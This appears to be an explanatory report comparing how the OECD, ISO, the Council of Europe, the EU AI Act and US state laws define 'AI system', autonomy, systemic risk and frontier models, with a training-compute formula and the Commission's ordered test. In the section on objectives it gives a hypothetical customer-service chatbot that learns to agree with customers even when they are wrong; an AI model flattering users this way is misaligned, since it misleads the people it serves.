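# Official and research definitions of AI system, general-purpose model, systemic risk and frontier model

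## What the official documents are and what their definitions do

Since 2019, standards bodies, treaty organisations and legislatures have defined several artificial intelligence (AI) terms, including "AI system", "general-purpose AI model", "systemic risk" and "frontier model". Researchers often use the same terms differently. Laws now attach duties to these definitions, so a small difference in wording can determine whether a company has any duty to test its product, document it or report accidents involving it.

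In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for risks that arise when AI spreads through society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. They warn readers of the difference twice, in a footnote and in the glossary. Neither definition is wrong, because neither was meant to record what "systemic risk" means in general.

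### Reporting a meaning and fixing one

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, so it is false if nobody uses the word that way. A stipulative definition sets what a word means within one document, so it can be badly chosen but not false. The Safety Report's glossary entry for "frontier AI" contains both kinds. Bengio and colleagues first note that people sometimes use the term for AI at least as capable as today's most advanced. They then define it more loosely, for their own text, as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

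Defining AI by how people use the term is unlikely to work well, because usage keeps changing. *What is AI?*, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains the definition it gives to governments, mentions optical character recognition, the software that reads printed text. People once widely regarded it as AI. The general public no longer does, although the software still uses textbook AI methods. OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018 and found a continuum of features with no clear line across it. They therefore set a boundary themselves, and defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because they reasoned that policy makers can act on a system.

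Like this one, most official definitions start from ordinary usage and settle the cases it leaves open. Philosophers call these precising definitions. Someone applying the document follows the stipulated part and relies on the everyday sense of the word only where the official wording doesn't settle the case.

Researchers use definitions to specify what they are studying. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Their survey therefore covers these models. This choice imposes no legal duties, and a reader who finds it odd can set those studies aside. In a statute, the same choice could place a laboratory under an obligation or release it from one.

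A recent amendment to the AI Act shows how redefining a term can change a firm's legal position even when its software stays the same. Under the Act, some AI systems count as high-risk because they serve as a "safety component" of a product. Legislators redefined that term in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They thought the old wording left providers unable to tell whether their systems qualified and risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's approach justified. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that serves only convenience or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

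### What a law needs from a definition

The two complaints about "safety component", that it was unclear and that it caught too much, both appear on a list that the legal scholar Jonas Schuett had drawn up some years earlier. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a paper he revised after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, sets six requirements for a legal definition and traces each to its origin:

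- It must not be over-inclusive, that is, cover cases that the regulation's own objective gives no reason to regulate. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality.
- It must not be under-inclusive and miss cases it should have covered, or the regulation will not be effective.
- It must be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a particular case falls under it. EU law derives this from legal certainty, US law from the doctrine that a statute is void if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning.
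- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge, for the same reasons.
- It should be practicable: deciding a case should take little effort and only the information that people typically have.
- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

The last two requirements come from good legislative practice, not higher-ranking law, so a definition that fails them makes a statute clumsy but not necessarily invalid. The requirements also conflict with each other. A broad description of a technique will last longer than a narrow one, as Schuett notes, but it will be less precise.

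Schuett then argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define a law's material scope, meaning what the law applies to. Existing definitions cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also miss dangerous failures. Defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals, for example, excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Many definitions explain "intelligence" by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute, or replace it with an equally vague word such as "goal". Schuett grants that the definitions are flexible, since some have lasted for decades, and leaves open whether they are understandable and practicable.

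His alternative starts with the risk that lawmakers want to reduce and describes its causes: how developers built the system (techniques), what people use it for (applications) and what it can do (capabilities). A law might then cover facial recognition that is based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and used for law enforcement. By his own scoring, techniques and capabilities each fail both tests of inclusiveness when used alone, and applications fail one. They do better on precision and practicability, and combining them narrows what the law covers.

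Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most of the vague words courts already interpret in statutes, and that leaving its definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He concedes that lawyers from common-law countries, who are used to courts developing definitions, may mind this less than he does.

Schuett thought the Commission's 2021 proposal already followed this advice in substance. He called the term "AI" there an "empty shell", because the proposal's scope really depended on two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so more now depends on its definition of "AI system" than he wanted. His objection is weaker because the Act kept the list of high-risk uses, which determines most of the heavy duties. But it still applies, because at least one duty depends only on whether something counts as an AI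 system. Providers and deployers of any such system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union softened that duty in 2026, after finding that it burdened smaller firms in particular.

Schuett also doubted that anyone could define general intelligence in a machine precisely enough for a statute. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable general-purpose models faced a similar problem, and several of them turned to a numerical measure, the amount of computation used in training.

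### The documents and their legal force

ISO/IEC (2022), the international bodies for general and electrotechnical standards, wrote ISO/IEC 22989 as a vocabulary for use in other standards and in communication among interested parties. Using it is voluntary. Some standards acquire legal effect in the EU because the AI Act presumes that a provider who follows a "harmonised" standard complies with the matching requirements. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated that month.

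The OECD's Recommendation is not binding either. The OECD leaves regulatory choices to each jurisdiction and expects that users may need further criteria to narrow its definition in a particular context, which is close to Schuett's point.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up its Framework Convention as a binding treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. By then only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, as the Council of Europe announced. Under the terms the Council of Europe published, the treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the organisation. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them by member states. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over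 artificiële intelligentie*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, contains the EU's declaration that it will apply the Convention to private actors through the AI Act. The Act's wording is therefore likely to matter more than the treaty's for a company in the EU.

The AI Act itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies in stages. The general provisions, which include the definitions, have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the Act's list of definitions it changed only "safety component" and added two categories of company size, so "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" stand as they did in 2024. (The Parliament's timeline dates the amendment to 29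 May 2026. The regulation itself bears the date 8 July.)

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models rank below the Act. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the definitions, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule that reading. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards, not the Code, confer a presumption of conformity.

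In the United States, state laws set the binding definitions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

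| Document | Issuing body | Date | Legal force and status, early December 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC | July 2022 | Voluntary standard | AI system, model |
| Recommendation on AI | OECD | 2019; definition revised 2023 | Not binding | AI system |
| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Adopted May 2024 | Treaty; one ratification of the five it needs, at the last count in June 2026 | AI system |
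| AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | June 2024; amended July 2026 | Binding; applies in stages until August 2028 | AI system, general-purpose AI model, systemic risk |
| Guidelines on the AI Act | European Commission | February 2025 (AI system); July 2025 (general-purpose models) | The Commission's interpretation; does not bind courts | Explain the Act's terms |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, for the Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity | Elaborates systemic risk |
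| SB 53 | California | September 2025 | Binding; in force | Foundation model, frontier model, catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Frontier model |
| SB 315 | Illinois | July 2026 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Frontier model |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio | February 2026 | None; makes no policy recommendations | General-purpose AI, frontier AI, systemic risks |

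### Parameters, training and training compute

Several of these documents classify models partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model processes examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, which uses a very large and varied body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the model on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general.

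The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The word "compute" can refer to either, or to the hardware.

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four.

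Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is then C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 500 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would take about 18 days. Fine-tuning the same model on another billion tokens would add 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original training compute.

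The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the computation models do on long inputs. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use. C covers only the operations used to process training data, not those the model later performs for its users or those other models performed to generate the data.

### The reader's three tasks

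In the Safety Report's chapter on systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues report that AI has so far had no visible effect on overall employment, but that demand for early-career workers has weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing. A company lawyer who reads this first has to identify the meaning of "systemic", which here has the Report's sense and not the Act's. The lawyer then has to classify the company's own model by determining whether it is a general-purpose AI model under the Act and, if so, whether it has systemic risk. The employment finding doesn't answer either question. Finally, the lawyer has to decide whether the finding can be carried over to the Act. It concerns AI in general across a labour market, so it would bear on systemic risk as the Act defines it only if it were connected to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

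## How ISO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU word "AI system"

Classifying a product starts with deciding whether it is an AI system. The official definitions share much of their wording because their drafters borrowed from one another between 2019 and 2024. The table gives the key words of each definition.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2023 | Framework Convention, 2024 | AI Act, 2024 |
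|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "engineered system" | "machine-based system" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Route from input to output | Not specified | Not specified | "infers, from the input it receives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | "such as" content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
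| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | In a note only: "varying levels of automation" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2023 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | None | None | Systems vary in it "after deployment" | As OECD 2023 | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Effect on an environment | "influencing real or virtual environments" | None | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence" them | "can influence" them |

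### How the wording spread

The OECD Council adopted its original definition of "AI system" on 22 May 2019. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), repeats the OECD's phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It also listed "content" among the outputs more than a year before the OECD did.

OECD countries approved their revised definition on 8 November 2023. In a post explaining the revision, the OECD said it wanted to keep the definition accurate as generative AI spread and to align it with the rules that the EU and Japan were then preparing. Some of the new wording seems to have come from the EU. That winter, Karathanasis compared the revision with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act for the site AI-Regulation.com and found the two aligned except for the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". Parliament's draft therefore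 already had "explicit or implicit objectives". The final Act took the four missing words from the OECD. It also kept "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 text that the OECD had just dropped.

The Framework Convention copies the OECD's revised definition almost exactly. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) cites the quality of the OECD's work and the wish for governments to share one terminology. According to the report, the definition serves only the Convention and does not give the term a universal meaning. The OECD's revised definition dates from 2023. Some writers date it to 2024, when the OECD amended other parts of its Recommendation, as the Council of Europe's handbook page *AI Systems* points out.

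The OECD's 2019 wording is still law in the United States. Custis, Walker and colleagues, in a collection Aspen Digital published in 2026, trace its use in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress used the OECD's sentence to define "artificial intelligence" instead of "AI system", and added that such systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models and use "model inference" to formulate options. Presidents Biden and Trump used this definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, and several states had passed laws with similar wording by November 2025. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, uses the newer wording. Custis is wrong to count the EU's AI Act among the laws that use the 2019 text, as the Act's words on objectives and inference show.

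ISO's definition is also still in use. European standards bodies adopted the 2022 standard without modification, and in July 2026 Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, reissued a corrected version as *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026). A company in the EU may therefore follow a standard that refers to "human-defined objectives" and a law that refers to "explicit or implicit objectives".

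### Whose objectives

The OECD removed "human-defined" to reflect what it described as a scientific consensus that a system's objectives can be implicit. Karathanasis attributes the published explanation to Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. One of its examples is a self-driving system that developers program to obey traffic rules. The rules exist to protect lives, but nothing in the program represents that aim. Another is ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody programmed explicitly. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour.

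The explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published in March 2024 sorts objectives into four groups, which can overlap:

- explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, as in a game-playing program;
- objectives implicit in rules, such as "if the light is red, stop";
- objectives implicit in training data, which even the engineer may not know;
- objectives that are not fully known in advance, as when a recommender gradually learns what a user wants.

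Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot to give answers that customers rate highly. Customers prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree with them even when they are wrong. The company specified high ratings as the goal, hoping to get accurate help, but the chatbot's behaviour is best described by a goal nobody specified, which is to agree with customers.

Under the 2023 wording, this chatbot is an AI system whichever of the three counts as its objective. It is probably one under the older wording too, because high ratings are a human-defined objective and the chatbot produces its answers for that objective. The older wording would exclude it only if "objectives" meant the goals the trained system actually pursues. That reading is absurd because a product would stop being an AI system when its training went wrong, which is when a regulator would most want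 to examine it.

The older wording fits less well when one AI agent splits up a job and writes instructions for others, since a machine has then defined their objectives. Custis raises a similar doubt about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having models supervise the training of other models under principles that people wrote. But the OECD maintains that one can always trace a system's objectives back to the human who began its development. If indirect definition is enough, "human-defined" covers these agents too, and the revision did not change which systems count as AI systems. It did remove an argument that a company might have used to escape a rule. Walker proposes closing the same gap in US law with the words "direct or indirect human-defined objectives".

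The AI Act has a further safeguard against that argument. Under recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system's objectives may differ from its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The chatbot's intended purpose is therefore still customer service, whatever goal it picked up in training. The definition of intended purpose is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

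In the collection by Custis and colleagues, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects to the new phrase about implicit objectives. In machine learning an objective is usually a mathematical function that a developer writes down explicitly, so she asks what an implicit one would be. Her best guess is a step that a system works out for itself, such as fetching the bread when someone asks it for a sandwich. The OECD mainly means something else, although it too mentions "implicit sub-objectives". Mitchell's objection is fair, because a reader can't tell from the definition alone what the OECD means.

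She also thinks that deleting mention of the human developer makes AI look like something that exists apart from the people who build it. The OECD says that responsibility ultimately rests with humans and that its definition deliberately leaves liability to other rules. This answers the legal worry better than it answers her worry about what the public will come to believe.

### What "infers how to generate outputs" adds

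Read literally, ISO's definition covers a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages, provided its outputs are of the right kind. The program is an engineered system that generates outputs for objectives people defined, and ISO's list of outputs is open-ended. The OECD's 2019 wording excludes it hardly any better. The later addition of the verb "infers" gives readers grounds to exclude such a program, so it changed what the term covers more than any other revision.

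How much the word "infers" excludes from the definition depends on what it means. Machine-learning engineers use "inference" for running a finished model on new input. In the OECD's example, an object-recognition network classifies an image by passing its pixels through a long formula of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations. If "infers" meant only this, it would exclude very little, since a payroll program also passes its input through a formula. The OECD's memorandum therefore extends "infer how to generate outputs" to also cover building the system, when a model is derived from data or other inputs.

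Recital 12 also covers both stages and says that inference "transcends basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. It adds that the definition should not cover systems that automatically execute operations using rules defined only by people. The Council of Europe's explanatory report similarly distinguishes AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems". The OECD has no such exclusion and describes its definition as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex. Because of these accompanying texts, nearly identical wording covers less in the EU and under the Convention than at the OECD. The Commission's guidelines narrow the EU's reading further by naming kinds of software that the Commission considers outside the definition.

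A system that uses human-written rules can still fall under the Act. Recital 12 also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which infer from knowledge that people have encoded. An expert system, for instance, combines specialists' rules to reach conclusions about cases that none of the specialists considered. The payroll program only carries out the calculation its programmer wrote.

Whether IBM's chess computer Deep Blue counts as an AI system depends on what "infer" means. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which yield legal moves but not good ones. It found good moves largely by searching through possible continuations of the game, and the OECD treats this as reasoning that contributes to the system's intelligence. Mitchell argues that the definition wrongly excludes AI systems such as Deep Blue, the early chatbot ELIZA and the translation program SYSTRAN, because in her view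 none of them infers in either the technical or the everyday sense. ISO's entry for "inference" supports the OECD's reading, since it covers any reasoning from premises to conclusions, and the premises may be facts, rules, models or raw data.

Mitchell's case is better for ELIZA, which matched a user's sentences against patterns written by its programmer. Her example of the opposite error, a conventional weather forecast, is harder to dismiss. The forecast takes in sensor readings, applies equations from physics and produces predictions that lead farmers to change when they plant. Few people would call that AI, yet it meets the OECD's definition on a natural reading, and excluding it requires supplementary guidance.

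### Autonomy and automation

ISO defines "autonomy" much more strictly than the other bodies do. A system is autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. ISO calls anything less automation and grades it in a table. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reproduces the levels. At the lowest level, no automation, an operator fully controls the system. Next come assistance, partial automation, in which some sub-functions run by themselves, and conditional automation, in which an outside agent stands ready to take over. A highly automated system performs parts of its mission unaided, and a fully automated one performs all of it but still doesn't count as autonomous.

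The note to ISO's definition of "AI system" refers to levels of automation rather than autonomy. A later draft specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), uses the same vocabulary. It covers how people or other outside agents can take control of such systems and hand it back.

In the AI Act, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. ISO calls roughly the same thing automation. The OECD uses "autonomy" slightly more broadly than the Act does, to include learning as well as acting without human involvement.

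A coding agent told to fix a bug might work for six hours without help, deciding which files to read and which repairs to try, and stop when the tests pass. Under the Act, it has a high level of autonomy. In ISO's terms, it is fully automated but not autonomous, provided that it cannot replace the assigned task with another. A company that used ISO's meaning of "autonomous" to interpret the Act would conclude that hardly any product on the market was an AI system.

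Researchers who write about autonomous agents usually use "autonomous" in a sense close to the Act's, though often with a further condition. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a control engineering paper, defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can reach those goals, under those uncertainties, without outside intervention. For the same goals, a system is more autonomous if it can handle more uncertainty. Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, start from a definition used in defence studies, under which a system that follows rules permitting no deviation is automated, while an autonomous system must be able to compose and choose between courses of action. The coding agent, which selects the means to a goal that a person supplies, is autonomous under both definitions.

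Few other definitions therefore agree with ISO's entry. The Bavarian research institute bidt points out in *Autonomous systems* that it contradicts definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the German academy acatech, both of which assume that someone else sets the goal. The institute also asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. Definitions also vary within EU law. Under the Machinery Regulation, a mobile machine has an autonomous mode if it maintains its essential safety functions without an operator's constant interaction. bidt objects that a machine would then stop being autonomous if its safety function failed, though one would rather call it unsafe.

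ISO's narrow sense of "autonomy" describes a system that can change its own goals, an ability that matters to safety researchers. A study showing that agents work for longer without supervision shows greater autonomy as most researchers and the AI Act use the word. In ISO's vocabulary, it shows a higher level of automation and is not evidence that the agents can change their own goals.

The definitions also place autonomy differently. The OECD has mentioned it in a separate second sentence since 2019. It reworded that sentence in 2023 because "operate with varying levels" could wrongly suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The AI Act keeps the older phrase but puts it in the main definition. This placement and the recital's "some degree" suggest that a system with no independence from its operator would fall outside the Act but not outside the OECD's definition. The gap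 is probably small, because a system that infers its outputs normally has some independence.

Neither text requires a particular level of autonomy, which helps because people find levels hard to judge. In a survey experiment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in *Classifying AI Systems*, participants used different frameworks to sort systems. They were consistently accurate about a system's level of impact but struggled with its level of autonomy. Autonomy is also difficult to measure from outside. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) found that existing measures work only during design or testing, and that none relied on watching a system in operation.

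Disagreements about an AI system's level of autonomy will matter more if lawmakers attach duties to those levels. The think tank interface has proposed a five-level autonomy scale for AI agents and wants legal responsibility to shift towards developers as autonomy rises and users lose control. Under such a rule, who pays for an accident would depend on the level assigned to the agent.

### Differences that are only verbal

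Adaptiveness is optional under both the Act and the OECD's text. It refers to systems that keep learning in use, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. Under the Act a system "may exhibit" adaptiveness, and under the OECD's text systems vary in it, so a model that its developer froze before release also qualifies. The OECD mentions adaptiveness because it makes regulation harder. Tests at the time of release may no longer hold once a system has changed, so a regulator would need assurances about every future version, whatever data it had learned from.

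The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI. It regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view the word did not widen the definition. Whether content falls under those categories still has some importance for US law, where the list of outputs contains neither "such as" nor "content". Walker argues that the 2020 statute covers text and image generators anyway, because they work by prediction, but concedes that someone could read it otherwise. ISO's vocabulary supports his reading, because a "prediction" as it defines the term need not concern the future and can include translating a text or creating a synthetic image.

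The OECD replaced "real" environments with "physical" environments because virtual environments are also real. The Convention refers to outputs that "may" influence an environment, while the Act uses "can", but the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* treats the two definitions as aligned. ISO's definition doesn't mention influence on an environment, though it is hard to think of an output that someone uses without it influencing anything.

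"Engineered" and "machine-based" could differ in scope in unusual cases. In the Act, "machine-based" means only that the system runs on machines. Custis suggests that ISO's "engineered system" might also include human components, such as the people who label data. In a content-moderation service where software flags posts and staff decide on them, both definitions cover the software, but ISO's could also count the staff as part of the AI system, which would be a less natural reading of the Act.

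### The rational agent and the discipline

Researchers have their own definitions, which serve a different purpose. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020), a law article, cites the four approaches to AI that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*: acting humanly, thinking humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Russell and Norvig prefer to study AI as rational action. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected value E[U | a, e], where U is a measure of performance and e is everything the agent has perceived or already knows.

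This describes an ideal for designers to approach, and it makes a poor boundary for a law. Real systems fall short of it, and a regulator would want to cover a diagnostic program that often chooses badly. None of the official definitions requires a system to perform well. Without the rationality requirement, the idea of an agent is too broad, and Russell and Norvig acknowledge that even a pocket calculator could be described as one. Still, the official texts share its basic elements of inputs from an environment, an objective, and outputs that affect the environment. ISO's separate entry for "AI agent" is closer to the textbook. It describes an automated entity that senses its environment and acts "to achieve its goals", and it doesn't require humans to have defined those goals.

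The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 used Russell and Norvig's categories, defining AI through a list that includes systems designed to think or act like a human and systems designed to act rationally. Congress moved to the OECD's wording two years later, but Walker found that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a White House budget office memorandum of 2025 still refer to the older list, so anyone applying either of them has to use a definition outside the OECD family.

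ISO defines "artificial intelligence" only as a field, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". The definition is partly circular, because a note to "AI system" says these systems can use techniques related to artificial intelligence. In ISO's vocabulary, a university's research programme is AI and the chatbot it builds is an AI system, whereas under the US statute of 2020 only the chatbot is AI.

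## Deciding whether a piece of software is an AI system

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that was built with any of the techniques listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex grouped the techniques into machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

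Glauner (2022) argues in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that the draft definition covered almost all software, as he had told German and French parliamentarians in May 2021. A program that computes the mean of some numbers uses a statistical procedure, so it would have counted as AI. He was right about the wording, but the damage would probably have been smaller than he feared, because the draft imposed its heavy duties only on AI systems with certain listed uses.

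Legislators then dropped the annex. Recital 12 names machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable a system to infer, but leaves out the statistical group. Legislators also replaced "software" with "machine-based system", which closed a gap Glauner had noticed, since engineers can build AI directly into hardware.

*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from a definition by method to one by function. It finds that the functional definition's main criterion, the ability to "infer how to generate outputs", remains vague when applied to real examples. Critics of the draft mostly called its definition too broad, while critics of the final Act call it unclear.

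### An ordered test

The Act requires the Commission to explain the definition in guidelines. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. Six are mandatory. The other is adaptiveness, which a system may have or lack. The Commission sets no order for checking them, but it saves work to begin with the ones that nearly all software meets:

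1. **Machine.** Does the system run on a machine? Quantum computers count, and so do biological systems that can compute.
2. **Objectives.** Does it have a goal, whether a developer encoded it or one can only deduce it from the system's behaviour?
3. **Outputs.** Does it produce something like a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision?
4. **Influence.** Can the output affect a physical or virtual environment?
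5. **Autonomy.** Does it generate the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying that output? A system can pass even if someone types in all the inputs by hand.
6. **Inference.** Did it derive a model from data through machine learning, or does it reason from knowledge that people encoded? If neither, it is not an AI system.
7. **Exclusions.** If it does infer, is the inference so limited that the system belongs to one of the groups the Commission leaves out?

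Hardly any program fails before step 6. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Villalobos-Quesada, points out that spell checkers and appointment schedulers that follow fixed rules have objectives, produce outputs and influence their surroundings. She also asks which software would fail the autonomy test if any automatic processing were enough to pass it. Judging by the Commission's example, almost none would, because a system that turns manual inputs into an output by itself already has "some degree of independence of action".

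So most cases depend on inference. The Commission distinguishes the phase when developers build a system from the phase when people use it, and an element of the definition need not be present in both. It takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase. A system that learned from data before its release can therefore pass step 6 even if it has applied a fixed formula ever since.

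### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission thinks some systems can infer only "in a narrow manner", with little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their output. It also leaves out software that doesn't infer at all. Its exclusions form four groups:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query that finds everyone who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, a program that calculates a population average from a survey, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to improve them.
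- **Classical heuristics** are experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions without learning from data. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves.
- **Simple prediction** covers systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. One example always forecasts that a share price will equal its historical average. Another uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's, and a third estimates how long a support request will take from the mean of past requests.
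- **Methods that only improve or speed up established optimisation** may use machine learning and still fall outside. In one example, a learned model approximates turbulence or the physics of clouds so that a conventional weather simulation runs faster. In another, it predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth.

The survey average is close to Glauner's example, so the Commission has done what he wanted on this point. The weather simulation example partly answers Margaret Mitchell's objection that the OECD's definition covers conventional forecasts. If a forecast that uses machine learning can fall outside the Act, one that relies on physics alone should too.

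Some of the Commission's reasoning is weak. It suggests that one sign of basic data processing is that people have used a system "in consolidated manner for many years". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls this reason "bizarre" and argues that a system's age should be irrelevant. That objection seems right. Banks have used neural networks to read cheques since the 1990s, and few people would say those aren't AI systems.

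The exclusion for simple prediction has a different problem, because it depends on performance. The Commission excludes these systems even though it concedes that they may technically rely on machine learning. Read literally, the exclusion would apply to a neural network that forecasts sales no better than an average of past sales, but not to the same network once its developer had trained it properly. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the Commission sets no performance threshold.

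### A tax calculator, a chess program and a chatbot

The table compares the guidelines with ISO's definition and with textbook usage for four kinds of software.

| Software | Commission's guidelines | ISO/IEC 22989, read literally | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator with fixed rules | Not an AI system | AI system | Neither AI nor machine learning |
| Chess program using search | Not an AI system, though the guidelines are inconsistent | AI system | AI, but not machine learning |
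| Chatbot built on a language model | AI system | AI system | Machine learning |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Disputed | AI system | Machine learning |

ISO's definition covers a payroll program, so it also covers all four of these. To exclude the tax calculator, a reader has to rely on ISO's accompanying note about AI techniques. Textbooks separate the cases better. In the standard textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), computer scientist Tom Mitchell defines a program as learning if its performance at a task improves with experience. Russell and Norvig's textbook covers AI more widely, including search and logic as well as learning.

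Suppose a tax calculator applies a 20% rate to income above €10,000. For an income of €30,000, it returns €4,000. The programmer wrote every rule it uses, so the calculator fails at step 6.

The answer is less clear for software that encodes an entire tax code and works through hundreds of rules to find which reliefs a person can claim. It resembles the early expert systems for medical diagnosis that the Commission counts as AI, which also run on rules that people wrote. The Commission doesn't explain how much chaining of rules turns a calculation into reasoning, and elsewhere it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying what makes them different.

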